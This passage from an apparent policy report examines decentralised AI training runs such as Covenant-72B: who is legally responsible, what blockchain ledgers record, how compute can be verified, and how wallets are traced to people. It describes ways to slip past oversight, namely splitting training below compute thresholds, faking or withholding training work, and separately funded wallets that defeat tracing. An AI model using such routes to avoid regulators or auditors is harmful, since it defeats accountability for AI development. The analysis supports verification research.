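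Responsibility can also become unclear when several groups train the same model one after another. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If three unrelated groups each added 30% to the compute of the previous version, they would more than double the total without any of them exceeding the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still act if the model's abilities changed significantly.

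### Suing a group that has no company

In two disputes about financial services, US courts have already considered whether a group of token holders can be responsible for breaking the law. Both involved a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions through votes by its token holders.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, sued a DAO that offered leveraged cryptocurrency trading without the required registration. The company bZeroX had built the service and transferred control to the DAO in 2021. The CFTC alleged that bZeroX's founders did this partly to put the service beyond regulators' reach. The agency delivered the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. After the judge asked it to serve an identifiable token holder as well,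 it served the two founders.

The federal court in California held in December 2022 that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category for people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. Industry groups had argued that a DAO could not be sued. Nobody appeared on the DAO's behalf, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment. It found that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to shut down.

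*Samuels v. Lido DAO* dealt with the liability of particular investors. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards on the Ethereum blockchain and keeps part of the proceeds. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. In November 2024, another judge of the same court held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. The judge let the claims continue against three of the firms, which had allegedly helped govern Lido, and dismissed the fourth because the complaint described too little involvement on its part.

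The two rulings would make it hard for a token-governed training project to argue that it cannot be sued because it has no company. New York's definition of a person includes "association", as the commodities statute's does, so the reasoning in *Ooki* would carry over quite easily to the RAISE Act. Under *Lido*, large investors could be liable if they helped to run the project, which gives them a reason to make sure someone files the reports.

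But neither ruling is strong authority. In *Ooki* the defendant did not defend itself, and in *Lido* the judge had to assume the facts in the complaint were true. Other courts do not have to follow these rulings, and neither court applied a law on AI. Who counts as a "body" under EU law is a separate question.

The rulings also give little guidance on contributors. The CFTC treated token holders who had voted as members of Ooki DAO, and one of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this had no basis in law. Even under the CFTC's approach, someone who lends a machine and never votes would not be a member. Partnership law generally distinguishes people who share profits as owners from people who receive a share as payment for their services. Earning tokens might make a contributor look more like a partner in a business, but contributors usually resemble the second group.

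A judgment against a DAO may also do little to help a regulator that wants information. A court can impose a penalty or close a website without much cooperation from the members. But to get a risk assessment or a summary of the training data, the regulator needs someone who knows the answers and is willing to write them down. That will usually be the run creator, whether or not the court considers the DAO responsible.

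### Runs with a named organiser and runs without one

Epoch AI points out that decentralised projects limit the size of model that regulation can affect, to the extent that enforcement relies on training taking place in big data centres. This is a fair warning about rules that depend on detecting hardware, but it is less of a problem for duties on developers, because the best-known training networks have all had a company in charge of the run. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, Nous Research organised Consilience, Pluralis organised Pluralis-8B and Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B. All four published the results under their own names, so a regulator could start with the papers to find out who trained the models.

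There are practical reasons for this. Someone has to pay for development, prepare the data, fix the run when it goes wrong and persuade people to join. When Covenant-72B stopped improving at the expected rate during training, for instance, its team reduced the weight given to the contributors' combined updates. The companies also want credit, because a successful run helps them attract investors and more contributors.

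These reasons could weaken as the software improves. Gensyn has stopped running official swarms, but its RL Swarm code remains public, so other people can launch their own. A run creator could fund a run from a new wallet, use published code and release the parameters through an anonymous account. EU and US law would apply to the creator, a natural person, as they do to a company, but a regulator would not know whom to hold to the duty to report.

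EU law has a partial answer to a missing developer. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider. The guidelines do not apply this rule when the developer never excluded the EU but cannot be found. Extending the rule to that case would give the Commission a company to contact, but it would also make that company answer for training data and design choices it may know nothing about. The extension would not help if people downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers.

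## What does the ledger show about who trained what?

If a regulator cannot find the run creator, or the run creator kept poor records, it has to rely on public information, which for a wallet-based network is mostly the ledger. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a survey of AI projects built on blockchains, that a ledger gives "full traceability" of contributions and of the use of data, computing power and models. The ledgers of actual training networks record much less than that. They show fairly reliably which wallets took part and what they earned, but the evidence of what those wallets computed is in files stored elsewhere, which the files' owners can delete.

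### What an audit record needs

A useful record would let an outsider establish six things about each contribution:

- which wallet acted;
- which model it worked on, and which version;
- which data it used;
- how much computation it did;
- when it did the work;
- where the machine was.

The model version matters because the model changes after every round, and an update calculated from an old copy may harm it. The amount of computation matters for compute thresholds, and the location matters for export controls. The outsider also needs a way to tell a true entry from a false one without relying on whoever wrote it.

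### What Bittensor's training subnet records

Bittensor's ledger has a complete description of each subnet at any block, which the developer documentation calls the metagraph. An auditor can read from it which hotkey held which slot, how validators scored that hotkey and what it earned.

Each contributor to Subnet 3 creates a storage bucket (an online folder) and posts its location and a read key on the blockchain, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on Covenant-72B. Anyone can look up what a hotkey has posted this way with a query described in Bittensor's *commitment*. Contributors exchange files through these buckets rather than directly, so the ledger does not need to contain their machines' internet addresses.

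Everything large is stored off-chain. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, or 288 gigabytes at four bytes each. The contributors' software compressed each update by a factor of about 146, to about 2 gigabytes. With an average of 24.4 contributors submitting work in each of roughly 5,500 rounds, the updates for the whole run would total about 270 terabytes. The training text was also off-chain, in online storage. The main validator kept the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that latecomers needed, and the team published the finished model on Hugging Face.

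In Bittensor, "weights" are the scores that a validator gives contributors. One function commits "a hash of the neuron's weights" to the blockchain. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of data, and this one is a fingerprint of the scores. The function doesn't record anything about the AI model's parameters, but an auditor reading the documentation could mistake the hash for a fingerprint of the model.

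### Psyche and INTELLECT-2

Psyche puts more of a run's organisation on its ledger. According to Nous Research's documentation, a program on the Solana blockchain holds the run's settings, the list of participants, the current training step and a random seed for each round. The seed determines who processes which batch of data, so anyone can work out the assignments afterwards. The program also picks some participants at random as witnesses, who post a compact summary of whose results they received. The results themselves travel directly between the machines.

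INTELLECT-2 needed a different kind of evidence because its outside contributors only wrote practice answers. Prime Intellect's technical report describes a check called TOPLOC that has contributors send a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A validator feeds the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is much faster than writing the answer because the model can process all the words at once. TOPLOC gives good evidence of which model version produced an answer, but the answers and fingerprints are off-chain. The check also does not cover the machines that updated the parameters.

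| The record should show | Covenant-72B | Psyche | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | On-chain: hotkey, coldkey and slot | On-chain: list of participants | On-chain: registered addresses |
| Model and version | Off-chain: checkpoints and small samples of parameters | On-chain: settings and training step; the model is off-chain | Off-chain: fingerprints tied to a model version |
| Data | Assignments follow a fixed rule; the validator tests whether contributors used them | Assignments follow from an on-chain seed | A fixed rule selects the questions; answers are off-chain |
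| Amount of computation | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Time | On-chain for registrations and scores; storage timestamps for updates | On-chain for each round | On-chain for registrations; file records for answers |
| Place | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded on-chain |

None of the three ledgers contains a measurement of computation, which is the quantity that most rules on AI developers depend on.

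### Following one contributor through Covenant-72B

Suppose an auditor wants to know what one hotkey did in the Covenant-72B run, which began on 12 September 2025.

The registration entry proves that somebody with the coldkey paid the fee and put this hotkey into, say, slot 41 of Subnet 3 at a particular block. It does not identify the model being trained. The subnet trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters before Covenant-72B, so the auditor must match the block's date with the dates Covenant AI published. The auditor must also follow the hotkey rather than the slot, since a slot can pass to somebody else.

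The hotkey's next entry gives the location of a storage bucket. The entry proves that the hotkey's holder pointed to that bucket, but not that they owned it. The key for reading the bucket is public, so another contributor could copy the key and the location into their own entry.

The auditor can then work out which text the contributor was supposed to use. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, Subnet 3's scoring system. In that design, the software uses a seed, the contributor's identity and the round number to select each contributor's text. Anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the selection, but this doesn't show whether the contributor used the assigned text.

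The update itself is the first link that depends on trust. According to the Gauntlet paper, a contributor submits an update by writing a file to their own storage bucket. The paper does not describe posting a hash of the file on the blockchain, so an auditor cannot use the ledger to check whether the file in the bucket today is the one the validator scored. The timestamp from Cloudflare, the storage company, may help, but the audit then depends on Cloudflare's records. If the contributor has deleted the file, the auditor cannot check it at all.

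Some of the files may well be gone. In January 2026, *revert/TP* (joellidin, 2026), a change to the network's code, limited a storage clean-up script to deleting files whose names begin with "checkpoint", "gradient" or "start_window". This does not prove that anyone ran the script on the Covenant-72B files, but their size, 270 terabytes, would be a good reason to delete some of them. The script no longer deleted lists of selected contributors, so an auditor might be able to find out whose updates went into a round without being able to inspect the updates themselves. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 10 April 2026, according to Own Your Mind's podcast page *Templar's Exit*, and it is unclear who would now be responsible for keeping the files.

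If every file had survived, the auditor could get surprisingly far. As the Covenant-72B paper by Lidin and colleagues explains, the network calculates each new version of the model as follows:

new model = old model − α × average of the selected updates

The number α sets the step size, which was 1 for most of the run and 0.65 towards the end. After some scaling to stop one large update from dominating, the calculation takes only subtraction and averaging. An auditor could start from one published checkpoint, apply the stored updates round by round and arrive at the next, apart from rounding errors. This would be strong evidence that the files in those buckets produced the model, without repeating any of the training. But each version builds on the one before, so a single missing update would leave a gap.

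When the validator posts its scores, the ledger entries prove that its key gave the hotkey a particular score. Whether the score was deserved depends on the validator's honesty and on its software, which did not always work. Covenant AI reports that the model's size made the validator unstable, for example by exhausting its memory, and that contributors could lose synchronisation as a result. During such a failure, it would be particularly hard to tell which version of the model a contributor was using.

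The blockchain then uses a public formula to calculate the rewards from the validators' scores. The auditor can therefore prove that this hotkey held a slot during the run, pointed to a bucket, received certain scores and earned a certain amount. It is very plausible that the hotkey helped train Covenant-72B, but the auditor would need the files to prove it.

### Why a signature does not prove computation

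A contributor's signature on the statement "I trained on 11.8 million tokens" is equally valid whether the contributor ran eight graphics cards for 20 minutes or copied someone else's file in a few seconds.

In Subnet 3, the signature is even further removed from the work. The hotkey signs the entry that points to the bucket, but anyone with write access to the storage account can upload updates. A contributor could give a colleague that access and leave all the training to them, and the ledger would look the same.

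A contributor can also do real computation that damages the model. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an introduction to the subnet, describes how someone disrupted the whole network one Christmas Day by sending updates containing very large numbers. The developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Valid signatures would not have prevented the disruption, though they could help show which key was responsible.

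Gauntlet therefore tests the updates themselves by comparing their effects on assigned and random text. It keeps a running average of the results, which should be above zero for a contributor who trains on the assigned text and close to zero for one who ignores it. The test provides statistical evidence about a contributor's habits but cannot prove what happened in a particular round, because a contributor who did the assigned work in most rounds and cheated in a few could still have a positive average.

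### Why rewards do not measure FLOP

A contributor who does more useful training tends to earn more. In a simulation for the Gauntlet paper, one contributor processed twice the standard amount of text and received a clearly higher rating. But the formula does not allow a regulator to work backwards from the rewards to the computation.

Gauntlet subtracts the lowest contributor's score from everyone's, squares the results and divides each by their sum. Suppose four contributors have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4:

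| Score | Score minus the lowest | Squared | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 64% |

The contributor in the first row earns nothing, but may have trained for the full 20 minutes. The contributor in the last row has twice the score of the one in the second row and earns nine times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose squaring to encourage people to run one strong machine under one registration rather than several weak ones. The shares always add up to 100%, so if all four contributors doubled their computation and kept the same relative scores, their rewards would not change.

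The scores also include past performance. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run that first used Gauntlet, the validators could fully evaluate only five contributors in each round, and the others kept ratings based on earlier rounds. Learn Bittensor reports that some contributors did good work until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept earning for a while. The network checks for this, but some of those contributors' rewards correspond to no computation.

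An auditor could ignore the rewards and assume that each contributor did the standard amount of work. For Covenant-72B, this was 30 batches of 192 sequences, with 2,048 tokens in each sequence:

30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million tokens per round

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (11.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per round

But contributors were free to improve their software or use more chips. The eight B200s that the organisers expected could in theory perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations in 20 minutes at 16-bit precision. That is roughly four times the standard amount, so even the recommended hardware left some room for extra work.

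The differences can be much larger. Covenant AI's *grail-v0* describes another Bittensor subnet, where contributors generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. One A100 chip running the standard software produced about 128 answers per time window, while the top contributor produced more than 7,000. Covenant AI concluded that this contributor probably had several chips or machines. An auditor who assumed one standard machine per hotkey would have underestimated the contributor's output by a factor of about 55.

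The organisers have the same difficulty. Contributors send only updates, so Covenant AI could not count the tokens they processed in the Covenant-72B run. It estimated the total from the number of contributors, batch size, number of batches and sequence length, then corrected for failed uploads. When contributors became faster, it shortened the time window to keep the estimate close to the true count. For the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter model, which had no such adjustment, the Gauntlet paper gives only a range of 100 to 200 billion tokens. An estimate at the midpoint could be off by 33%, slightly more than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in compute estimates.

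The total for Covenant-72B is probably accurate enough to compare with the legal thresholds, because it is almost five times the closest one. Dividing that total among the wallets is much harder.

### What commitments would add

The simplest improvement would be to post a hash of every update on the ledger before the validator scores it. Anyone who later received the file could compare its hash with the one on the ledger to see whether it was the original. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for all of Covenant-72B's updates would take up about 4.3 megabytes, compared with 270 terabytes for the updates themselves. Bittensor already has a function for committing short pieces of data to the blockchain, so this would be fairly easy and take few resources.

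Posting a hash in advance is called a commitment. Contributors could also commit to the data they were about to use, and the run creator could commit to each checkpoint. These commitments would fix the order of events and stop people from changing their account of the run later, but they would not prove that training turned one checkpoint into the next.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to check this for large training runs. AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory. An inspector would later read the logs of a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that accounts for each fingerprint. The inspector could repeat parts of the training to test the record. Governments would also have to track who owned large numbers of chips, so that a developer could not use a hidden cluster.

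This scheme could work unexpectedly well on a network like Covenant-72B, because all synchronised contributors start each round with the same model. If an inspector found matching fingerprints in two unrelated data centres, that would be good evidence that both were taking part in the same run. A cloud company's billing records can't show this. But the inspector would need access to the chips, and a wallet address doesn't reveal where they are. The chips would also need a logging function that contributors' existing hardware was not built to provide.

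Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked out the checking stage in more detail in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also from 2023. The developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can then retrain from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the developer's. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only selected parts. Even an honest repeat may not match exactly, because different chips can round numbers differently. A dishonest developer may try to hide changes within that margin.

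They therefore add a test that takes less computation. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the batches the developer claims came immediately before it. The developer must also commit in advance to the source of the run's random choices, which makes it harder to arrange the data to hide something. In experiments on small language models, these methods caught a wide range of attacks, although a developer might still be able to add a small amount of undisclosed data without being caught.

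Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text relies on much the same effect. Covenant-72B is therefore probably the largest live run to have used a test of this kind, but it was not a controlled trial. Lidin and colleagues report how many updates the validator left out, but apparently not how many of those came from cheats or how many cheats it missed. The simulation in the Gauntlet paper followed only three contributors: a normal one, one with extra data and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The score seems to respond to real differences, which is encouraging, but the evidence that it would withstand someone determined to fool it is quite weak.

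Stricter methods repeat the computation. In *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025), several providers do the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they disagree and repeats only that one. This guarantees a correct result if at least one provider is honest, but it requires software that gives identical results on different chips, and doing the job twice roughly doubles the cost.

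The Gauntlet paper raises another objection to strict proofs, which check that a contributor performed exactly the prescribed calculation. Gauntlet is designed to let contributors change the method if this improves the model, so a contributor who used extra text or better settings would fail a strict check. This is a drawback for a network that needs good updates, but a regulator who wants to know how much computation took place would probably prefer the strict check. No public test of a full proof at the scale of Covenant-72B appears to exist.

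A commitment is also of limited use once the file is gone. *PoGO* (2025), a design for a blockchain that rewards AI training, requires users to post a model's hash and pay rent for its storage. When the rent runs out, the other computers may discard the model. An auditor who arrived after the model was discarded would still have the hash but no model to compare it with. Keeping every update for years would be expensive, but a network could keep all the hashes, regular checkpoints and a random sample of complete rounds. An auditor could then repeat the sampled rounds, and contributors would not know in advance which rounds those would be.

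### How cloud companies' records compare

A cloud company's records are useful for nearly the opposite questions from the ledger. As in the example of the Brazilian contributor, the company can work out how much computation a customer could have done, but it normally doesn't know which training run the work was for.

| | Public ledger | Cloud company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Wallet address | Customer account, often with billing details |
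| Computation | Scores and rewards only | Chip type and hours |
| Location | Usually missing | Data centre |
| Connection to the run | Slot, scores and rewards on the subnet | Usually missing |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The company, and authorities with a legal right to ask |
| Later changes | Very hard to make | The company can alter or delete entries |

The ledger is hard to alter, which protects entries once they are written but doesn't make them accurate. If a validator posts an undeserved score, the ledger preserves that score permanently. Lui and colleagues similarly warn that an unalterable record helps auditors but can't by itself stop participants from submitting harmful work.

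A cloud company could change its records and an outsider might never find out, but it has good reasons to keep them accurate. Customers complain if they are billed for too many hours, and the company loses money if it records too few. A bill that both sides accepted is therefore quite good evidence of how long the chips were rented, though the customer may have left them idle for some of that time.

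The ledger and cloud companies' traffic logs would be most useful together. Cloud companies might fail to detect a split run from traffic alone because, as Kryś and colleagues warn, developers could disguise the pattern by delaying some exchanges. On Subnet 3, the ledger already shows which hotkeys were active at the same time and where their buckets were. An investigator with a cloud company's traffic logs could look for the rented machines that uploaded files to those buckets, rather than guess from timing alone.

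For Covenant-72B, Cloudflare may have the most useful private records, because every contributor stored updates there. If it kept detailed logs, they could show which account uploaded each file, when, and from which internet address, even after the file was deleted. They would not show how many chips produced the file. An authority would need a legal basis to request the logs, and would have to do so before Cloudflare deleted them.

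## Can a wallet be traced to a person?

Cloudflare's logs would help with only one run. Tracing payments is a more general way to find a wallet's owner, because a network that pays contributors in tokens leaves a public record of where those tokens go. Researchers and police have traced Bitcoin payments since the early 2010s. They work out which addresses have the same owner, then look for one whose owner they can name.

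### Grouping Bitcoin addresses

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the whole Bitcoin ledger, which then contained about 16 million transactions and 12 million addresses.

Their rules depend on how Bitcoin handles money. A wallet holds separate coins of different sizes, each attached to an address, and has to spend each coin whole, a little like a banknote. Suppose someone has a coin worth 3 bitcoins at address A and another worth 4 at address B, and wants to pay a shop 6. The transaction uses up both coins. It sends 6 bitcoins to the shop and 1 back to the buyer as change, usually at a new address, C, that the wallet software creates.

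When a transaction spends coins from addresses A and B, the shared-input rule assigns both addresses to the same user, because the sender needed the private keys for both. If a later transaction combines coins from B and D, the rule assigns A, B and D to the same user. Meiklejohn and colleagues considered this rule quite safe. It is less safe now, because people can use CoinJoin to build a joint transaction in which each person signs only for their own coins.

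The change rule adds C to the group, but the team had to guess which payment was the change. They labelled an address as change only if it had never appeared on the ledger before and every other recipient in the transaction had. They also excluded newly created coins and transactions that returned the change to one of the original addresses.

In a first attempt, 13% of the supposed change addresses later received more money, which a single-use address should not do. Many of these payments were winnings from a betting site. The error rate fell to 0.17% when the team ignored those payments and waited a week before labelling an address. Even so, the rule merged 1.6 million addresses into one group that contained both the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road. The team had to exclude more kinds of transaction to break it up. A few wrong links can create such a large group because each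 one joins two entire groups.

To name the groups, the researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet companies, shops, gambling sites and other services. Each transaction revealed at least one address that the service used. The researchers labelled 1,070 addresses by hand in this way, then used the grouping rules to extend the labels to more than 1.8 million.

Nearly all of these labels were names of companies. The team did not identify the individuals who paid these companies, but it could see when a suspicious payment reached a company that might know who sent it. It followed the money from seven thefts, and in six cases some of the money went to known exchanges. One thief stole 3,171 bitcoins from the gambling site Betcoin in April 2012, left them untouched for almost a year, and then sent about 374 of them to exchanges. An agency with subpoena power could have asked those exchanges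 whose accounts received the coins. Where thieves had moved the money in more complicated ways, the team often could not be confident that it still belonged to the same person.

Researchers have rarely tested these rules for grouping addresses against wallets with known owners. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) calls the practice "more intuitive than rigorous" and cites only one earlier study that checked the rules against real wallets. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) also warns that the rules can group unrelated addresses. A group of addresses can therefore give an investigator a good lead, but by itself it is weak evidence that the addresses share an owner.

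### Ledgers that record balances

Ethereum, Solana and Bittensor work more like bank accounts, with a balance for each address. A payment moves an amount from one balance to another. An ordinary payment has one sender and produces no change, so neither Bitcoin rule applies. But people tend to keep using the same few accounts, so a single address may reveal more of its owner's history than a Bitcoin address would.

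In 2020, the computer scientist Friedhelm Victor proposed three replacement rules for Ethereum. The most effective one relies on how exchanges accept deposits. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to its main wallet, so two addresses that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. The other two rules link addresses that collect tokens from a free giveaway and then pool them, and addresses where one has been authorised to spend another's tokens. Across Ethereum's first four years, the three rules together grouped 17.9% of active user addresses and identified more than 340,000 people or organisations that probably controlled several addresses.

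The deposit rule should also work for a training network whose rewards people can sell. If five Bittensor contributors send their TAO to the same deposit address at an exchange, an auditor has reason to suspect that they are one operator. The rule can also mislead, because a shop that accepts payments straight into its exchange account would appear to own all its customers' wallets.

Bittensor's ledger shows which coldkey owns each hotkey, so anyone can see that ten hotkeys registered under one coldkey belong to the same operator. Using ten separate coldkeys avoids this direct link, but each one needs some TAO to pay its registration fee, and the ledger records which wallet sent it. The source of a new wallet's first funds is often a useful clue, because it may be another of the operator's wallets or an exchange, which has customer records.

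### What exchanges know

A group of addresses becomes much more useful once an investigator can link it to outside information. Fröwis et al. (2020) give as examples the name of the exchange that hosts a wallet and the account holder's personal details. The exchange's name is often public or can be found with a test purchase. The exchange keeps the account holder's details on file, and an investigator normally needs a subpoena, a court order or the exchange's voluntary help to get them.

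An exchange that follows KYC rules verifies a customer's name before the customer trades. It also records which deposit address it gave each customer, so it can link a single payment to a named person. In 2013, when there were fewer alternatives to exchanges, Meiklejohn and colleagues called them "chokepoints" and argued that nobody could convert large sums into ordinary money without one. Their argument applied only to large sums.

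The "travel rule" makes crypto companies collect information on transfers as well as on customers. When a bank wires money, it must pass on the names of the payer and the recipient. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this requirement to exchanges and other companies that hold or transfer cryptocurrency for customers. If a customer of one exchange pays a customer of another, both companies should have both names.

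This works badly when one end of the transfer is a self-held wallet, whose owner keeps the private key without involving a company. No company at that end can receive or check the names. Most contributors to a network like Covenant-72B probably use such a wallet.

### The rules on self-held wallets

FATF, the EU and the United States all allow people to hold their own wallets, and none of them requires the owner to register. Their rules apply to companies, so they take effect when money moves between a company and a self-held wallet.

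| | Between two companies | Between a company and a self-held wallet | Between two self-held wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF standards | Names accompany the payment; countries may relax the checks below 1,000 dollars or euros | The company gets both names from its own customer | No direct duties; countries should assess the risk |
| EU | Names accompany every payment, however small | Above €1,000, the company must also assess whether its customer controls the wallet | No duties under the transfer rules |
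| United States | Names accompany payments of $3,000 or more | Ordinary record-keeping; no special check of the wallet's owner | No duties under the travel rule |

FATF's standards are not law, and countries decide how to implement them. Its 2021 guidance says that the requirements apply to intermediaries, so they don't directly cover payments between two private individuals. Countries that consider these payments too risky can go further, for example by making companies treat self-held wallets with extra caution.

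The EU's regulation on transfers, which has applied since 30 December 2024, is the strictest of the three. If a contributor buys €2,000 of TAO on a European exchange and withdraws it to their own wallet, the exchange has to assess whether they control that wallet, perhaps by asking for a message signed with its private key. The exchange then has a record linking a verified person to a wallet address before anyone suspects that person of anything. At TAO's July 2024 price of about $230, the check would apply to withdrawals above roughly five TAO. Someone who withdrew less, or who later moved the TAO to a second wallet, would leave a weaker link.

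From 10 July 2027, another EU regulation will ban crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that handle coins designed to hide transactions. It exempts companies that only supply wallet software or devices and do not control customers' money.

In December 2020, FinCEN proposed a US rule that would have come close to identifying the owners of self-held wallets. Banks and exchanges would have had to verify their customers and keep records for transfers above $3,000 to or from such a wallet, and report those above $10,000. FinCEN never finalized the rule, and a January 2025 executive order committed the government to protecting people's ability to hold their own cryptocurrency. Exchanges in the United States must still identify their customers and report suspicious activity.

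### The 2024 theft from Bittensor users

A large theft in 2024 shows how tracing works on Bittensor, the blockchain that later hosted Covenant-72B. On 22 May, somebody uploaded a fake update of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a website where programmers download code. *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a company that helped with the response, explains that the attacker had changed a single file. When a user unlocked a wallet, the altered code sent the wallet's private keys to a website with nearly the same name as the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor.

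The thief used the keys to take 1,030.9 TAO on 30 May, 28,368 on 1 June and 32,395 on 2 July, a total of 61,793.9 TAO from 32 wallets. Published dollar values differ mainly because TAO's price changed. News reports valued the July theft at $8 million. The victims' side later valued all three thefts at about $30.3 million, using prices from February 2025.

According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the attack on 2 July began at 7:06 p.m. The foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later. At 7:41 it put the blockchain's validators (here, the computers that add blocks, not those that score training) behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The chain was still halted a day and a half later. This was a remarkable degree of control over a network described as decentralised. The halt probably limited the losses,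 but it did not identify the thief.

The thief had meanwhile been moving TAO across a bridge, a service that exchanges tokens on one blockchain for equivalent tokens on another. Manifold and the bridge's operators shut it down at 7:31, after 3,000 TAO had gone through to Ethereum. The thief, apparently unaware of the shutdown, sent another 10,000, which got stuck.

The rest of the July money went to exchanges. In January 2025 JustM2J, a company to which victims had assigned their legal claims, filed a lawsuit that traced 8,295 TAO to a deposit address at KuCoin and 11,100 to one at MEXC. *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), an order issued on 7 February by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, sets out these allegations. The two amounts and the 13,000 TAO sent to the bridge account for all of that day's theft. So about 60% of the stolen tokens went to two companies that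 could at least be asked who held the accounts.

JustM2J alleged that the money from the June theft crossed the bridge and was converted into several cryptocurrencies, and that most of it then reached deposit addresses at eight exchange services. Some passed through Railgun, which hides transaction details. The listed destinations accounted for about $9.7 million of the alleged $13 million, and the court noted that the company had not explained the gap. The court refused to freeze the accounts at that stage, but granted part of the request for early access to evidence. Before allowing a demand for an unknown defendant's identity, a court like this one considers whether the defendant is a real person who can be sued, what the plaintiff has already done to find them, whether the claim could survive a motion to dismiss, and whether the demand is likely to produce a name.

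### How the suspects were named

The lawsuit named two former employees of the foundation and a man whose job application the foundation had rejected. All three asked the court to dismiss the case, and no court has found that any of them took part in the theft.

Much of the case against them comes from outside the ledger. JustM2J alleges that one defendant was among only six people with the key needed to upload Bittensor's software to PyPI, and that users of a subnet run by the defendants were told to install the false version. The ledger evidence is less direct. Two of the defendants once used an Ethereum wallet to publish a digital collectible (an NFT). According to the complaint, this wallet later sent money, through other addresses, to a suspected laundering service that had also handled stolen funds.

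By August 2025, JustM2J had subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase for records on eight addresses that it considered indirectly connected to the defendants. Coinbase paused its response while the defendants tried to stop the evidence-gathering. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let most of the evidence-gathering continue. One defendant objected that a forensic investigation of the blockchain had not traced any stolen money to any of the three defendants. The court replied that a complaint might not need to show where the money was, since taking control of the victims' keys could be enough. This reply concerned only what a plaintiff has to allege and did not resolve the factual objection.

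Rekt's *Bittensor* recounts that the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT published the thief's address soon after the July 2024 attack. In October 2025 he claimed to have followed part of the money through Railgun. According to Protos' *ZachXBT cracks Railgun privacy to expose Bittensor hacker*, he matched deposits with withdrawals of similar amounts made shortly afterwards, then followed the withdrawals to purchases of anime-themed NFTs at inflated prices and to an address that one of the defendants had funded. That defendant denies involvement, but Protos reports that he has admitted owning the wallets ZachXBT identified.

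*How Criminals Used Anime NFTs To Launder $28 Million Bittensor Hack* (Manning, 2025) reports that ZachXBT had high confidence in the Railgun matches but conceded that the evidence against the suspect was circumstantial. Only about $100,000 was linked to the NFTs. Even if the wallets' ownership is settled, the source of their money is still disputed.

In November 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim under the main US anti-hacking statute because it did not count the stolen tokens or the cost of tracing them as losses that the statute covers. Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025) reports that the claim of illegal interception survived. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

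The investigators knew that only a few people could have uploaded the file, and the suspects had used their wallets for other projects under known nicknames. A regulator would have neither clue when looking for an ordinary contributor, a stranger who joined a training run with a new wallet.

### Where the trail can end

The University of Zurich's *Behavior-Based Address Clustering in Account-Based Blockchains* notes that it is hard to estimate how many people are active on a ledger because extra addresses are free. Grouping rules link wallets to one operator if the wallets pay each other or share a deposit address, but an operator who funds ten wallets separately and keeps their money apart still looks like ten people. Covenant-72B's count of at least 70 contributors could therefore fall if an auditor found shared deposit addresses, but finding none would not confirm the count.

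One wallet may represent several people. Meiklejohn and colleagues distinguish between controlling an address and owning the money in it, since a wallet company may control thousands of addresses on behalf of its customers. In a training network, a firm could register one hotkey, run machines that belong to twenty investors and divide the rewards privately. Tracing the rewards to an exchange would then identify the firm or whoever manages its account, but might not identify anyone who owned or operated the hardware.

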